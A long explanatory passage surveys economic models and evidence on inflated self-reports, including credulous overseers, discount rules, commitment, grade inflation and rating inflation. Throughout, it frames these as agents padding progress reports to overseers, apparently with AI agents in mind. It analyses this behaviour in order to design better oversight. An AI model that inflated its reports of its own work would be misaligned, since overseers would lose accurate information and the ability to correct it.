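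On a capped scale, credulity also makes claims pile up. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) constructs an equilibrium in which agents at low levels inflate their claims by *b*/*q*, where *b* is the agent's bias and *q* is the share of credulous overseers, while agents at different high levels make the same claims. This requires *b*/*q* to be smaller than the scale's range, so with a bias of 10 points out of 100, more than one overseer in ten must be credulous. As the credulous share falls, fewer levels have a claim of their own. Warning credulous overseers can therefore reduce what the others learn, whereas reducing the agent's bias increases it. One detail of the construction is strained. No agent claims less than *b*/*q*, but if one did, strategic overseers would take the claim to mean the very top of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani chose this interpretation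 to deter agents from making such low claims.

Credulous overseers restrain an agent only if they might rate it higher than it wants. If even an agent at 0 would like a credulous overseer to put it at the top of the scale, the maximum is the most attractive claim for every agent, and in Kartik's equilibrium they all make it. A worker whose pay rises with each point of estimated progress can never be rated too high for its liking, so credulous overseers only give it a reason to exaggerate, and any restraint has to come from elsewhere.

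### What the results depend on

The exact figures depend on assuming squared losses and, on the capped scale, evenly spread levels. Inflation and the pile-up hold more generally. Kartik proves both for a broad class of preferences in which the agent always wants a somewhat higher estimate than the overseer would choose, and each further step of exaggeration hurts the agent more than the last.

The penalty has to rise with the size of the lie. A flat fine for any false report would give an agent that had decided to lie no reason to stop at 20 points. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) cites 2026 work by Caskey in which penalties have an upper limit. In that work, the agents at the bottom can end up making the same claim, the reverse of Kartik's pattern. An overseer who sees claims bunched at one end of a scale therefore can't assume they would stay there under a different penalty.

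It also matters that the agent is penalized for the literal falsehood and not for its effect. A penalty only for misleading reports would not apply to a predictable 20-point exaggeration, because the overseer can subtract it. Bertomeu and Cheynel study a model where the language itself is imprecise and lying is already penalized. They find that adding a penalty for misleading the overseer makes reports more informative but also more inflated. The agent makes its report more precise to avoid misleading the overseer. The overseer then gives the report more weight, so the agent gains more from each point of exaggeration.

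Imprecise language also makes penalties for lying less effective. Suppose an agent's work is 60% done, but the official checklist scores it at 70%, and any penalty depends on how far the report is from the checklist score. A heavier penalty then moves the report closer to 70%, not 60%. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that when this kind of penalty is the only restraint, raising it reduces inflation but gives the overseer no more information.

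Bertomeu considers agents who each have a private standard, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Two agents at the same true level may then make different claims, because each is penalized for departing from its own standard. He looks at equilibria in which the overseer's estimate changes smoothly with the report. In these equilibria, the unused gap between 0.79 and 1 would close, although reports can still pile up at the top. A small penalty for lying can also bring the overseer's estimate close to the truth, because agents inflate so much that differences between their standards hardly matter. The agents incur heavy penalties for this inflation, as in the simpler model.

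Finally, the overseer has to know *b* and *k*, or at least the inflation that results from them. In the model, every agent has the same bias and lying cost, so the overseer can decode all reports below the pile-up with one rule. If agents differ in either, no single rule can decode them all.

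## Which kinds of discounting increase inflation, and which reduce it?

The agent in the last section wanted the overseer's estimate to be a fixed distance above the truth, and it inflated more when the overseer discounted more. But how an agent responds to discounting depends on what it wants the overseer to believe, and on whether the overseer subtracts the same number of points from every report or shrinks every report by the same percentage.

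### Wanting to be understood and wanting to look good

An agent that only wants to be understood cancels a proportional discount as readily as a fixed one. If the overseer halves every figure, the agent doubles its own, so an agent at 40 reports 80. The overseer is then right to halve the reports, so this pattern can persist, as it can with a fixed discount. But on a scale that stops at 100, doubling makes every agent at 50 or above report 100, while offsetting a fixed discount of 20 does so only for agents at 80 or above.

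A worker whose pay rises with each point of the overseer's estimate has a different motive, because no estimate is too high. Let *g* be what the worker gains from one more point in the estimate. Let β be the overseer's *responsiveness*, the number of points by which the estimate rises when the report rises by one. It is 1 under any fixed subtraction and 0.5 under halving. One more point of inflation then earns the worker *g*β. If inflating by *i* points costs *ci*²/2, the next point costs about *ci*, and the worker stops where gain and cost are equal:

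*i* = *g*β/*c*

The size of a fixed subtraction does not appear in this formula. The subtraction lowers the estimate by the same amount whatever the worker reports, so it gives no reason to change the report. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, the worker inflates by 20 points whether the overseer believes everything, subtracts 20, or subtracts 40. If the overseer halves the report instead, inflation falls to 10 points, because each exaggerated point raises the estimate by only half a point.

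The table shows what each kind of agent reports if its true level is 60 and the scale has no top.

| Overseer's rule | Agent that wants to be understood | Agent that wants the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the report | 60 | 80 |
| Subtract 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Subtract 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Halve the report | 120 | 70 |

Discounting therefore causes inflation among agents in the middle column but not among those in the last column. For agents in the last column, a fixed subtraction just corrects for inflation that would have happened anyway, and a proportional discount reduces inflation.

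Halving a report of 70 gives 35, which is much too low for an agent whose true level is 60. The overseer can correct this by adding a constant to every estimate. Ball (2019) points out in *Scoring Strategic Agents* that such a constant doesn't affect the agent's incentives, so the overseer can choose the value that makes estimates right on average. If true levels average 60, that value is 25. The agent at 60 then gets an estimate of 60, but an agent at 80 reports 90 and gets 70, which is 10 too low, and an agent at 40 reports 50 and gets 50, which is 10 too high. Making estimates depend less on reports reduces inflation, but it also makes good and bad work look more alike.

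Many agents fall between the two columns. A fixed subtraction increases inflation whenever an extra point is worth more to an agent with a low estimate than to one with a high estimate. This is true of the agent with a target in the last section and of a worker who needs a certain rating to keep a job. An approval threshold is the extreme case. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyzes it for overseers who fix their approval rule in advance. An overseer who doesn't know which motive an agent has could change the subtraction for a while and see whether the reports change with it.

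### Managers who fool nobody

Company managers who care about today's share price resemble the worker who wants the highest estimate. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, supposes they can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms. For example, a firm might cut back on client service, or raise prices and lose customers later. Investors can't see the borrowing but expect it, so they work out what earnings would have been without it and value the firm on that basis.

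Managers borrow until the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs the firm this much next year:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *w*) × (1 + *wa*/*r*)

Here *r* is the annual return that investors require, *w* is the share of their own stock that managers are about to sell, and *a* is how much investors raise their forecast of later earnings for each extra dollar earned now. If *r* and *w* are both 10% and *a* is 0.5, managers give up $1.83 next year to show one more dollar today. Managers who cared only about the firm's long-run value would give up no more than $1.10.

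Investors value the firm correctly in this equilibrium, but the firm has given up good investments to impress them. Stein compares the managers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer no borrowing and no correction, but if investors stopped correcting, managers could fool them by borrowing.

The amount that investors correct for does not affect how much managers distort earnings, because it is missing from the formula, just as the fixed subtraction was missing from the worker's. With the same *a*, managers would borrow exactly as much if investors trusted them completely. The correction takes away what managers would have gained, and it makes a manager who stops borrowing look worse than they really are.

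Inflation does depend on *a*, which represents the overseer's responsiveness. If *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, managers give up only $1.34 for the last dollar of inflation. Stein uses this to explain why start-ups can lose money for years without harming their share price. A start-up's current earnings reveal little about a future product, so investors barely respond to them. Its managers therefore have less reason to inflate earnings than managers of mature firms.

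The model is hard to test because investors aren't fooled and the borrowing leaves few traces in the accounts. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, and the economist Michael Jensen cited this to argue that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market. Stein replies that prices would rise in his model too, because investors know that managers who require an 83% return before they invest announce only excellent projects.

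Economists call this kind of behavior *signal jamming*, and Stein borrowed the method from Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers. Holmström's managers inflate their output by working harder. In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018), the market subtracts the effort it expects from the output it sees, and treats the rest as a mixture of ability and luck. If managers put in less effort than the market expects, it attributes the shortfall to low ability or bad luck. This distortion may be welcome because the employer gets real work out of it, whereas an overseer gets nothing from padded progress reports.

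### When agents inflate by different amounts

Subtracting a fixed amount recovers the true level as long as all agents inflate equally. Suppose instead that at every true level, half the agents report honestly and half add 20 points. A report of 80 might come from an honest agent at 80 or an inflator at 60. The overseer's best estimate is 70, a discount of 10 points, and the same discount applies to all other reports.

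Suppose an overseer subtracts 10 points from every self-report. An honest agent whose true score is 70 reports 70, and the overseer estimates 60. An inflator whose true score is 60 reports 80, and the overseer estimates 70. The average of the two estimates is correct, but the overseer ranks the worse agent higher and will give it the next job.

If a fraction *p* of agents inflate their reports by 20 points, a discount of 20*p* points corrects the average. Honest agents then end up 20*p* points below their true level, and inflators 20(1 − *p*) points above theirs. The gap is always 20 points, so agents don't gain more from inflating as inflation spreads. But honest agents fall further below their true level. They lose nothing when everyone is honest, 10 points when half are, and nearly 20 when only one honest agent is left.

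This can drive out honest reporting in two ways. Some honest agents may only want to be understood, so they add 10 points when the overseer subtracts 10. Average inflation then rises from 10 to 15, and the overseer subtracts 15. These agents respond by adding 15, then 17.5, and so on toward 20. Others may refuse to exaggerate, and they lose work to inflators. As they leave, *p* rises and those who remain fall further behind.

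The overseer's estimates eventually become more accurate. When half the agents were honest, every estimate was wrong by 10 points. Once all the agents inflate by 20, a discount of 20 makes every estimate correct. An overseer who looks only at the accuracy of its estimates may therefore see an improvement while honest agents are giving up or leaving.

In practice agents rarely become so uniform, because some can exaggerate more easily than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies agents who differ in both their *natural action*, which here is the report they would make if nothing depended on it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can raise that report. The overseer sees only the combined result. The paper finds that as the stakes rise, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

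They also find that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If a client starts to pay the agent based on the same progress report the overseer reads, each point of inflation earns the agent more. The gap in inflation between agents who are good at exaggerating and the rest then widens, and the original overseer learns less from the report even if it reads it just as carefully.

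### Responding less than the reports deserve

A flatter response helps here because it reduces the differences in inflation between agents as well as the average. If the overseer's responsiveness falls from 1 to 0.5, the inflator whose true value is 60 adds 10 points instead of 20 and reports 70, the same as the honest agent. At any lower responsiveness, the honest agent's report is higher.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much an overseer should discount reports if it wants accurate estimates and can fix its rule before the agents report. The overseer's estimate is β times the report, plus a constant. Each agent inflates by *m*βγ, where *m* is the stakes and γ is the agent's gaming ability.

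In their main example, true levels and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. To put this in points, let the standard deviation of true levels, which measures how widely they spread around their average, be 10 points. At full responsiveness, let inflation average 20 points with a standard deviation of 10. The overseer's average squared error is then

100 × [(1 − β)² + β⁴]

The first term comes from flattening real differences between agents and is zero at β = 1. The second comes from differences in how much agents game their reports and is zero at β = 0. The table gives the typical error (the square root of this figure) for four rules, each using the constant that makes its estimates right on average.

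| Overseer's rule | Responsiveness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reports | 0 | 10 points |
| Subtract the average inflation | 1 | 10 points |
| Keep revising until the rule fits the reports | 0.68 | 5.6 points |
| Fix the best rule in advance | 0.59 | 5.4 points |

In this example, an overseer who subtracts the average inflation and does nothing else might as well not read the reports.

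An overseer who keeps revising its rule settles at a responsiveness of 0.68. This is the equilibrium without commitment, because when agents expect 0.68, they send reports for which 0.68 is the best responsiveness. A slightly flatter rule does better. At 0.68, the average squared error is about 31.8, even though the overseer uses the reports as well as possible. If the overseer lowers its responsiveness to 0.63, agents game less, and the lowest error achievable with their reports falls to 28.4. The overseer now responds slightly too little to the reports, which adds only 1.0 to the error. A small departure from the best use of the reports adds very little error, and the reduction in gaming lowers the error by more.

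The improvement from 5.6 to 5.4 points is modest, but commitment can help much more when the agents with the best work are also the worst at exaggerating. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the equilibrium rule is hardly better than ignoring the reports, while the best committed rule is almost perfectly accurate. Commitment also matters more to an overseer who cares about the effort agents waste on gaming, since a flatter rule reduces that waste.

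In this example, doubling the stakes raises the typical error by more than commitment lowers it. The stakes double if a second reader uses the report in the same way and matters equally to the agents. Each reader's equilibrium responsiveness then falls to 0.5, but the typical error still rises from 5.6 to 7.1 points.

Flattening is the wrong remedy when all agents inflate equally, because the overseer can just subtract the inflation. It can also be wrong when the overseer wants to measure gaming ability as well as the other trait. Frankel and Kartik show that at *m* = 1, with the two traits unrelated, an overseer should respond more strongly than in equilibrium if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it is trying to measure.

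Exams may be a case of this kind. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for leading universities. Score gaps between richer and poorer students were wider on the entrance exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students prepared for it. But the higher stakes made scores more informative about how students later did at college. Preparing for an exam presumably builds knowledge or habits that are useful at college, while padding a progress report has no obvious similar benefit, so the result probably does not apply to an overseer who wants to know how much of a task is done.

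### A promise that is hard to keep

An overseer who has promised to respond weakly will want to break that promise once the reports arrive. In a simple example from Frankel and Kartik, a report takes one of two values, which can stand for "finished" and "unfinished". Suppose half of all tasks are finished, and agents with finished tasks always report them as finished. The overseer's estimate for a task runs from 0 for unfinished to 1 for finished. An agent with an unfinished task can falsely report it as finished, but doing so hurts the agent as much as a rise of 0.3 in the overseer's estimate would help it.

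If the overseer always forms the best estimate it can, every agent reports "finished" and the overseer estimates 0.5. An agent that admitted its task was unfinished would get 0, so it gains 0.5 by lying and loses only 0.3. Suppose the overseer instead commits to an estimate of 0.65 after "finished" and 0.35 after "unfinished". An agent then gains only 0.3 by lying, no more than it loses, so it has no incentive to lie. The overseer's typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

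But the overseer now knows which tasks are finished. It has promised to treat a finished task as though it had a 65% chance of being finished, and to give an agent with an unfinished task credit that both know is undeserved. The overseer could remove the error by using probabilities of 1 and 0 instead, but if agents expect it to do that, they all go back to reporting "finished".

The same thing happens with the numerical reports. Once agents have adapted to a responsiveness of 0.59, the overseer can cut its typical error from 5.4 to 5.1 points by switching to 0.74. Agents who expect this switch inflate more, which lowers the best responsiveness to 0.64. They then inflate less, which raises it to 0.71, and the swings shrink until it settles at 0.68. Ball describes the problem in general terms: a weaker response makes reports more informative, which in turn makes a stronger response worthwhile.

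Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank which deliberately underuses credit records puts itself at a disadvantage against other banks, as does a college that underuses test scores. Everyone who reads the reports benefits from reduced gaming, but only the reader who underuses them is put at a disadvantage. A large search engine is in a better position because websites tailor themselves to its rule in particular.

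Ball's solution is to hide the agent's individual features from the overseer. An intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, observes several features and combines them into one score by a rule that it fixes in advance, and the overseer sees only the score. The best rule gives some features less weight than an overseer who saw them would choose, to discourage agents from distorting them, and gives others more weight to compensate. The overseer can do no better than follow the score, because the score is right on average and the overseer cannot separate it into its features and reweight them.

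This can't help with a single figure such as "80% done", at least if the score is a simple linear rule. If the intermediary halves the figure, the overseer doubles it again. It can help only if there are at least two features and the amount of distortion varies more between agents for some features than for others. A feature that everyone can inflate by the same amount does no harm, however easy it is to inflate.

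Ball illustrates the method with two features that are equally informative before any distortion, where agents differ twice as much in their ability to distort the second as the first. An overseer who sees both features gives them weights of 0.34 and 0.28, while the best score uses about 0.35 and 0.27. By Ball's equations, using the best score lowers the average squared error by less than 0.2%, and even an overseer who could fully commit to its own rule would lower it by less than 1%. Distortion raises the error by about 13% in this example, so commitment removes very little of the harm. The benefit can be larger in practice. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without regard to it.

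Both models cover only linear rules, in which each extra point in a report has the same effect. Ball constructs other equilibria that the overseer would prefer when agents differ greatly in their ability to distort, but he considers them unrealistic because the overseer must punish every report that does not exactly match one of two values.

An overseer can also respond less, without promising to, because it knows more from other sources. In Holmström's model, the market weighs each new result against everything it has already learned. If a manager's ability never changes, and the first result is as informative as what the market knew beforehand, that result gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3 and the one after that 1/4. A manager with a long record therefore gains less from inflating the latest result. The overseer has no reason to abandon this weaker response, because it is the best use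 of what it knows. But a record helps only with lasting qualities such as skill. An agent's past results can't show how much of a new task it has done.

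## What does grade inflation show about the equilibrium and its remedies?

A college knows more than employers do about how good its students are, and it reports on them in grades. Employers, who are the overseers here, know that many grades are too high and have to decide how much weight to give an A. Colleges have inflated grades for decades, and several have tried to stop, so grading offers evidence about both inflation and its remedies.

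### Why honest grading doesn't last

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) models a school that knows whether this year's class is strong or weak, and employers who don't. Suppose 60 out of 100 students are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak one, and one year in four is strong. A good student is worth $100,000 a year to employers and a mediocre one $60,000. Employers see each student's grade and how many As the school gave, and they pay each student what students with that grade are worth on average.

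The school can give either 60 As or 30. It wants all its students to earn more, but it values a dollar earned by a good student three times as much as a dollar earned by any other student, perhaps because successful graduates donate more and improve its reputation.

Honest grading can't last. If employers trusted the school to grade honestly, they would pay $100,000 for an A in any year. In a weak year, the school could then give As to 30 mediocre students, raising each one's pay by $40,000 without lowering the good students' pay.

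Employers who expect this pay less for an A when the school gives 60 of them. If they pay $90,000, the school neither gains nor loses by inflating in a weak year. Giving 60 As would cost each of the 30 good students $10,000, which the school counts as $30,000, and would bring each of 30 mediocre students $30,000. If the school inflates in one weak year out of three, half of the years with 60 As are strong, and an A from a year with 60 As is worth $90,000 on average, which is what employers pay.

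In general, the share of weak years in which the school inflates is

*p* = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *G*/*g* × 1/(*R* − 1)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here *s* is the chance of a strong year, *G* and *g* are the numbers of good students in strong and weak years, and *R* is the extra weight on good students' pay, which is 3 in the example.

This inflation doesn't raise students' total pay. Over twelve typical years, it shifts $2.7 million in pay from good students to mediocre ones. Since the school cares more about its good students, it would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. But outsiders can't verify what kind of class the school had, so they can't hold it to that commitment.

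A school with more strong years inflates more, because its claim to have a strong class is more believable. If at least half the years in the example were strong, the school would give 60 As every year, and employers would learn nothing from the number of As. Chan and colleagues suggest that this may be why elite schools attract so many complaints.

If one employer in five took every A at face value, the school would inflate grades in 56% of weak years instead of 33%. The risk of exposure restrains the school, but employers' credulity does not, because the school never minds if they overrate its students. Chan and colleagues suggest that grades are lower in physics than in sociology because employers can more easily tell that a physics graduate did not deserve an A.

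### How inflation spreads

Employers can also compare schools, so a school's inflation misleads them more when its neighbor inflates too. Suppose that strong and weak years are equally common, that two schools have the same kind of year nine times out of ten, and that employers expect the first school to inflate in a third of its weak years. When the first school inflates and its neighbor grades honestly, employers put the chance that the first school's class is strong at 32% on average. If the neighbor inflates in half of its own weak years, that average rises to 57%.

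In a weak year, an honest school usually gives few As, which makes a neighboring school that gives many look suspicious. If both schools inflate, it looks like a good year for everyone. Employers trust that impression less than they would if they expected honest grades, but in Chan and colleagues' model their distrust never fully cancels the benefit each school gets from the other's inflation. Inflation at one school therefore encourages it at the other, which encourages more at the first. If schools respond with a delay, a single change at one of them can cause years of rising grades.

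Comparing schools is still worthwhile, because both inflate grades less than they would if their classes had nothing in common. But if two agents are both likely to exaggerate, an overseer should not treat agreement between their reports on similar work as strong evidence that the reports are accurate.

Inflation can spread even if employers know exactly how much each college inflates. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, assume that employers must pay everyone in the same job the same wage, whichever college they attended. The wage for good jobs then depends on the average quality of top-graded students from all colleges. A small college can give another mediocre student a top grade, and so a good job, without noticeably lowering that wage, so it relies on other colleges to maintain the reputation of top grades.

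Suppose a strong worker produces 1 unit in a good job, a weak worker produces nothing there, and anyone produces 0.6 in an ordinary job. Colleges inflate grades until only 60% of their top-graded students are strong, because if the share were any lower, employers would give those students ordinary jobs. A college where 30% of students are strong gives top grades to half its class, and one where 50% are strong gives them to 83%. Graduates of the second college produce 0.6 units on average, the same as if employers ignored grades and gave them all ordinary jobs. Honest grades would raise this average to 0.8.

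As other colleges inflate grades, the wage for good jobs falls. Employers become willing to hire weaker applicants, which gives each college more room to inflate. Colleges that refuse to inflate keep the wage up, which makes employers more demanding and leaves other colleges less room to inflate.

In both accounts, inflation would continue even if employers were told how many As a school gives. In Chan and colleagues' account, a school could end its own inflation by committing to honest grading, and would gain from doing so. In Yang and Yip's equilibrium, a small college would gain nothing by becoming honest alone, so colleges would have to act together. Yang and Yip's account is closer to the case of an overseer who applies one discount to every agent, where each agent's exaggeration lowers the value of everyone's reports.

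### Could vague grades improve teaching?

Boleslavsky and Cotton (2012), in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality*, reach a more favorable conclusion. In their model, two colleges produce one graduate each, and an employer hires the one who seems more likely to have high ability. The colleges first choose how much to invest in teaching, which the employer can see, and then choose how to grade.

Suppose a college gains 1 from placing its graduate and spends *q*² to give the graduate a probability *q* of being able. If grades reveal ability exactly, raising *q* by one percentage point raises the chance of placement by half a point, so each college stops investing at *q* = 25%. If colleges may give some able and less able graduates the same grade, each invests until *q* = 50%.

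Colleges invest more in teaching when grades are vague because the employer then relies more on a college's reputation. In this example, the employer ends up with an able graduate 67% of the time, compared with 44% under exact grades. Vague grades still do harm in themselves, since exact grades would raise the 67% to 75% if colleges kept teaching equally well, but the better teaching more than makes up for it.

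The result holds only if the employer can see how well a college teaches and colleges keep to the grading policy they announce. The school in Chan and colleagues' model doesn't meet the second condition. An overseer who can judge an agent only through its reports wouldn't meet the first.

### Have grades really risen?

The average grade at American colleges rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to 3.0 in 2006, on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to figures cited in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014). Boleslavsky and Cotton put the rise since the early 1980s at 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade, mostly from additional As. Some recent increases have been much faster. In Harvard's philosophy courses, the share of students who got As rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% ten years later, according to *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* (Rinard,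 2026).

*Is the Sky Falling* (2013) uses four nationally representative samples and finds that in the decades after 1972, grades rose at high schools but fell at four-year colleges overall. This conflicts with the college averages above, perhaps partly because the sources count different students and colleges. A rise at one university is therefore poor evidence of a rise nationwide.

Rising grades don't prove inflation, since students may be doing better work. *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* makes this point but cites British research that found evidence of inflation after controlling for student ability.

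The equilibrium models mainly explain why grades are too high, not why they keep rising. Grades can keep rising for a long time only if conditions keep changing or each side adjusts slowly. Chan and colleagues point to pressure from fee-paying students and to universities' use of student evaluations in deciding which teachers to promote. Yang and Yip point to the growing gap between good and bad jobs, which makes getting a good job more valuable. Neither paper tests its explanation against the alternatives.

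### Do employers correct for lenient grading?

Both models of inflation assume that employers, apart from any credulous ones, interpret grades correctly. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, tested this assumption on 23 admissions staff at a selective American university. Each judged nine invented applicants from colleges that the instructions described as similar in quality. The colleges' average grades were about 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6, and each applicant's average was 0.3 points below their college's, equal to it, or 0.3 points above it. The staff saw all these figures.

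They admitted 72% of applicants from the most lenient colleges and 12% of those from the strictest. A below-average student from a lenient college had a 30% chance of admission, slightly better than the 26% chance of an above-average student from a strict one.

The staff did correct somewhat for lenient grading. Moving from the strictest to the most lenient college raised an applicant's grades by 1.2 points and the admission rate by 60 percentage points. Within a college, a difference of 0.6 points raised the rate by 58 percentage points. A grade point due to leniency therefore raised the chance of admission about half as much as an earned one, whereas under a full correction it would not have raised it at all.

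In another experiment, 129 executives rated managers of airports where either 70% or 85% of flights had historically left on time. When managers had performed equally well relative to their airport's past, the executives rated those at the more punctual airports about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Based on how much the executives rewarded managers' own improvements, the 15-percentage-point advantage would have added nearly four points if they had not corrected for it. They therefore corrected for most of the advantage, but not all of it.

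Swift and colleagues asked online participants to bet on contestants in a weight-guessing game, to rule out the possibility that lenient colleges really do have better students, whatever the instructions say. They had randomly assigned contestants to lenient grading, which counted earlier guesses as correct within 30 pounds, or strict grading, which counted them as correct only within 4. Participants were told that the assignment was random, yet 81% of the contestants they chose had been graded leniently. The mistake made little difference to the outcome, since the chosen contestants averaged 3.56 correct guesses out of ten in the next round, compared with 3.67 for the contestants with the most accurate earlier guesses.

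Real admissions decisions showed a similar pattern. Among about 17,500 applicants to four American business schools, an extra tenth of a grade point helped as much when it came from a college's lenient grading as when it came from beating the college's average. The analysis controlled for test scores and college rankings, among other things. But the schools may not have known each college's average, and lenient colleges may differ in ways that the controls missed. Earlier work by the same team (Gino, Moore and colleagues, 2007, in *Correspondence Bias in Performance Evaluation*) also found that selectors favored people whose good results came from lenient grading or an easy task.

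The data in some of Francesca Gino's other work has been questioned. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in joint papers, Moore reports that Gino collected none of the data for the 2013 paper.

In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (Pu, Abel and Carpenter, 2026), 926 Americans acted as hiring managers and set pay for people who had taken a math test. Some managers saw grades from B− to B+, while others saw the same three bands of scores labeled A− to A+. Both groups gave nearly the same answers when asked where the cut-offs lay, so they seemed to know that the two scales carried the same information. Yet they estimated higher scores for candidates with As and offered them more pay.

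Coarse grades also led managers to rely more on what they already believed. Among managers who most strongly expected men to be better at math, the gap between offers to men and women was small with nine grades. It grew with three inflated grades to the equivalent of about 45 points on the math SAT, a college entrance exam.

Employers thus discount lenient grades too little, at least at first, so colleges have more reason to inflate than in the models with fully informed employers. The advantage may not last. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which inflated grades raised earnings at first, but the gain faded as employers learned how able workers were. They also cite 2025 work by Denning and others in which raising average grades lowered test scores and long-run earnings, which counts against the hope that inflation will improve education.

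### Five stars for everyone

Customers inflate ratings in online marketplaces. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a labor market where clients rate the freelancers they hire. Over the years, public ratings rose more than clients' satisfaction did. Clients were more candid in private feedback, which future clients could not see. When the platform began using that feedback in a score shown to future clients, the feedback started to inflate too.

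They attribute the inflation to clients not wanting to harm the people they rate. Once most freelancers have five stars, readers take four stars as a warning, so a client who was fairly satisfied gives five. This raises the average again and makes four stars look even worse. As in the 20-point example, the rater exaggerates because of how others will read an honest report.

*Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) shows that inflation can also arise when readers don't discount ratings. It describes a manager who tries to rate employees accurately but feels worse about rating someone too low than too high, and so errs upward when unsure how well an employee performed. This source of inflation disappears without that uncertainty, so better information for the manager would help in this case even if readers never changed how they interpret ratings.

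### What happened when colleges intervened

Starting in fall 2004, Wellesley, a small women's college near Boston, capped the average grade at 3.33, or a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Professors could exceed the cap if they explained in writing why a class deserved it. Economics and most science departments already met the cap, so Butcher and colleagues compared how their grades changed with changes in departments that had to grade more strictly.

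The cap lowered grades in the affected departments by about 0.17 points and made a straight A about 14 percentage points less likely. Professors gave fewer top grades, but very low grades hardly increased. From spring 2006, average grades rose slightly above the limit again.

Departments that graded more strictly lost enrollments and majors relative to the others, and students gave their professors lower ratings. A department would therefore have had little reason to adopt stricter grading alone. The cap also lowered grades much more for some students than for others, with drops of about 0.36 points for Black students and 0.30 for students with low verbal test scores. Butcher and colleagues note that such differences would appear if bunched top grades had previously hidden them. The new grades may therefore be more informative, but students who had benefited from the bunching are worse off.

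In 2004, Princeton set departments a target of no more than 35% A-range grades in undergraduate courses. Two years later, a university committee found no evidence that this had hurt students' job or graduate-school prospects, according to Pacific Standard's *There’s a Good Reason Grade Inflation Is Here to Stay*. The share of graduating seniors with full-time jobs had risen. But the committee acknowledged that hiring also depends on the economy and other factors, so these figures could easily miss the kind of harm that Swift and colleagues' experiments predict. Princeton abandoned the target in 2014. In September 2026, it was still silent while most of its peers were acting on grade inflation, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026).

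Cornell tried disclosure instead, publishing the median grade for each course online. Readers could then see whether an A was unusual, but students could also use the medians to choose courses. Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, found that students moved toward leniently graded courses after the medians appeared, which pushed grades up. Showing medians only to employers would avoid this, but employers might still discount grades too little. The admissions staff in Swift and colleagues' study saw the averages and corrected only about halfway.

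In May 2026, Harvard decided to limit As in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four, starting in fall 2027. A class of 100 can have 24 As, while a seminar of five can give everyone an A. The dean of undergraduate education has urged faculty to comply a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) reports that some arts courses are adopting more concrete criteria, while others are considering dropping letter grades.

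Outsiders can check a promise to give a fixed share of As, unlike a promise to grade honestly, but a fixed share treats strong and weak classes alike. The Harvard Crimson editorial board's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that students in highly selective courses such as Mathematics 55 will have to compete for a few As, however good they all are.

Chan and colleagues' model can be used to calculate this trade-off. If the school in the earlier example always gave 30 As, employers could trust every A, but 30 good students would get Bs in strong years, and the school would do slightly worse overall than with inflation. If the school counted good students' pay only twice as heavily as other students', it would inflate twice as often as in that example, and limiting it to 30 As would leave it slightly better off. In both cases, the school would do better with honest grading than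 with either inflation or the limit.

Harvard's limit on As also doesn't apply to A-minuses. Rinard wants grading that keeps As within the limit while letting everyone who does excellent work earn an A-minus. That is fairer to a strong class, but if many teachers do the same and become lenient about what counts as excellent, the inflation will move from As to A-minuses. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

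### How self-reports differ from grades

A school reports on other people, and some of the harm from its inflated grades falls on good students, whom it wants to help. An agent that reports on a single task has no comparable group to protect. The closest match to a school is an agent that reports on many tasks and wants credit for its best work. If it calls weak work excellent, overseers will take its praise of good work less seriously.

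Teachers and clients may also inflate ratings out of kindness, or because the people they rate can complain, leave or give them a bad rating in return. Hiding the ratings from those people might help. An agent that rates itself has reason to inflate even without such pressure, because it gains directly from a better report. Hiding the report would not help in this case, because the only party to hide it from is the overseer.

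The most useful difference between grades and progress reports is that an overseer can often compare a progress report with a log of the work, and can then penalize a false claim without limiting how many true ones an agent may make. Employers have no record of how many students in a class deserved an A, which is why colleges resort to fixed shares and averages.

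## Do readers who expect exaggeration discount it by the right amount?

A jury deciding how much to award for pain has no record to check either. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure, and the jurors know that the lawyer has an incentive to name a high one. If they discount it correctly, the plaintiff should gain nothing by exaggerating.

Nobody knows what a year of pain is worth, so researchers can't compare an award with the right answer. But they can show different people the same evidence and change only the amount the lawyer demands. Jurors who fully discounted exaggeration would give much the same award whatever the demand. They might reasonably respond to it a little, because most jurors don't know the usual award for such injuries and the lawyer presumably does.

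### The pull of a number

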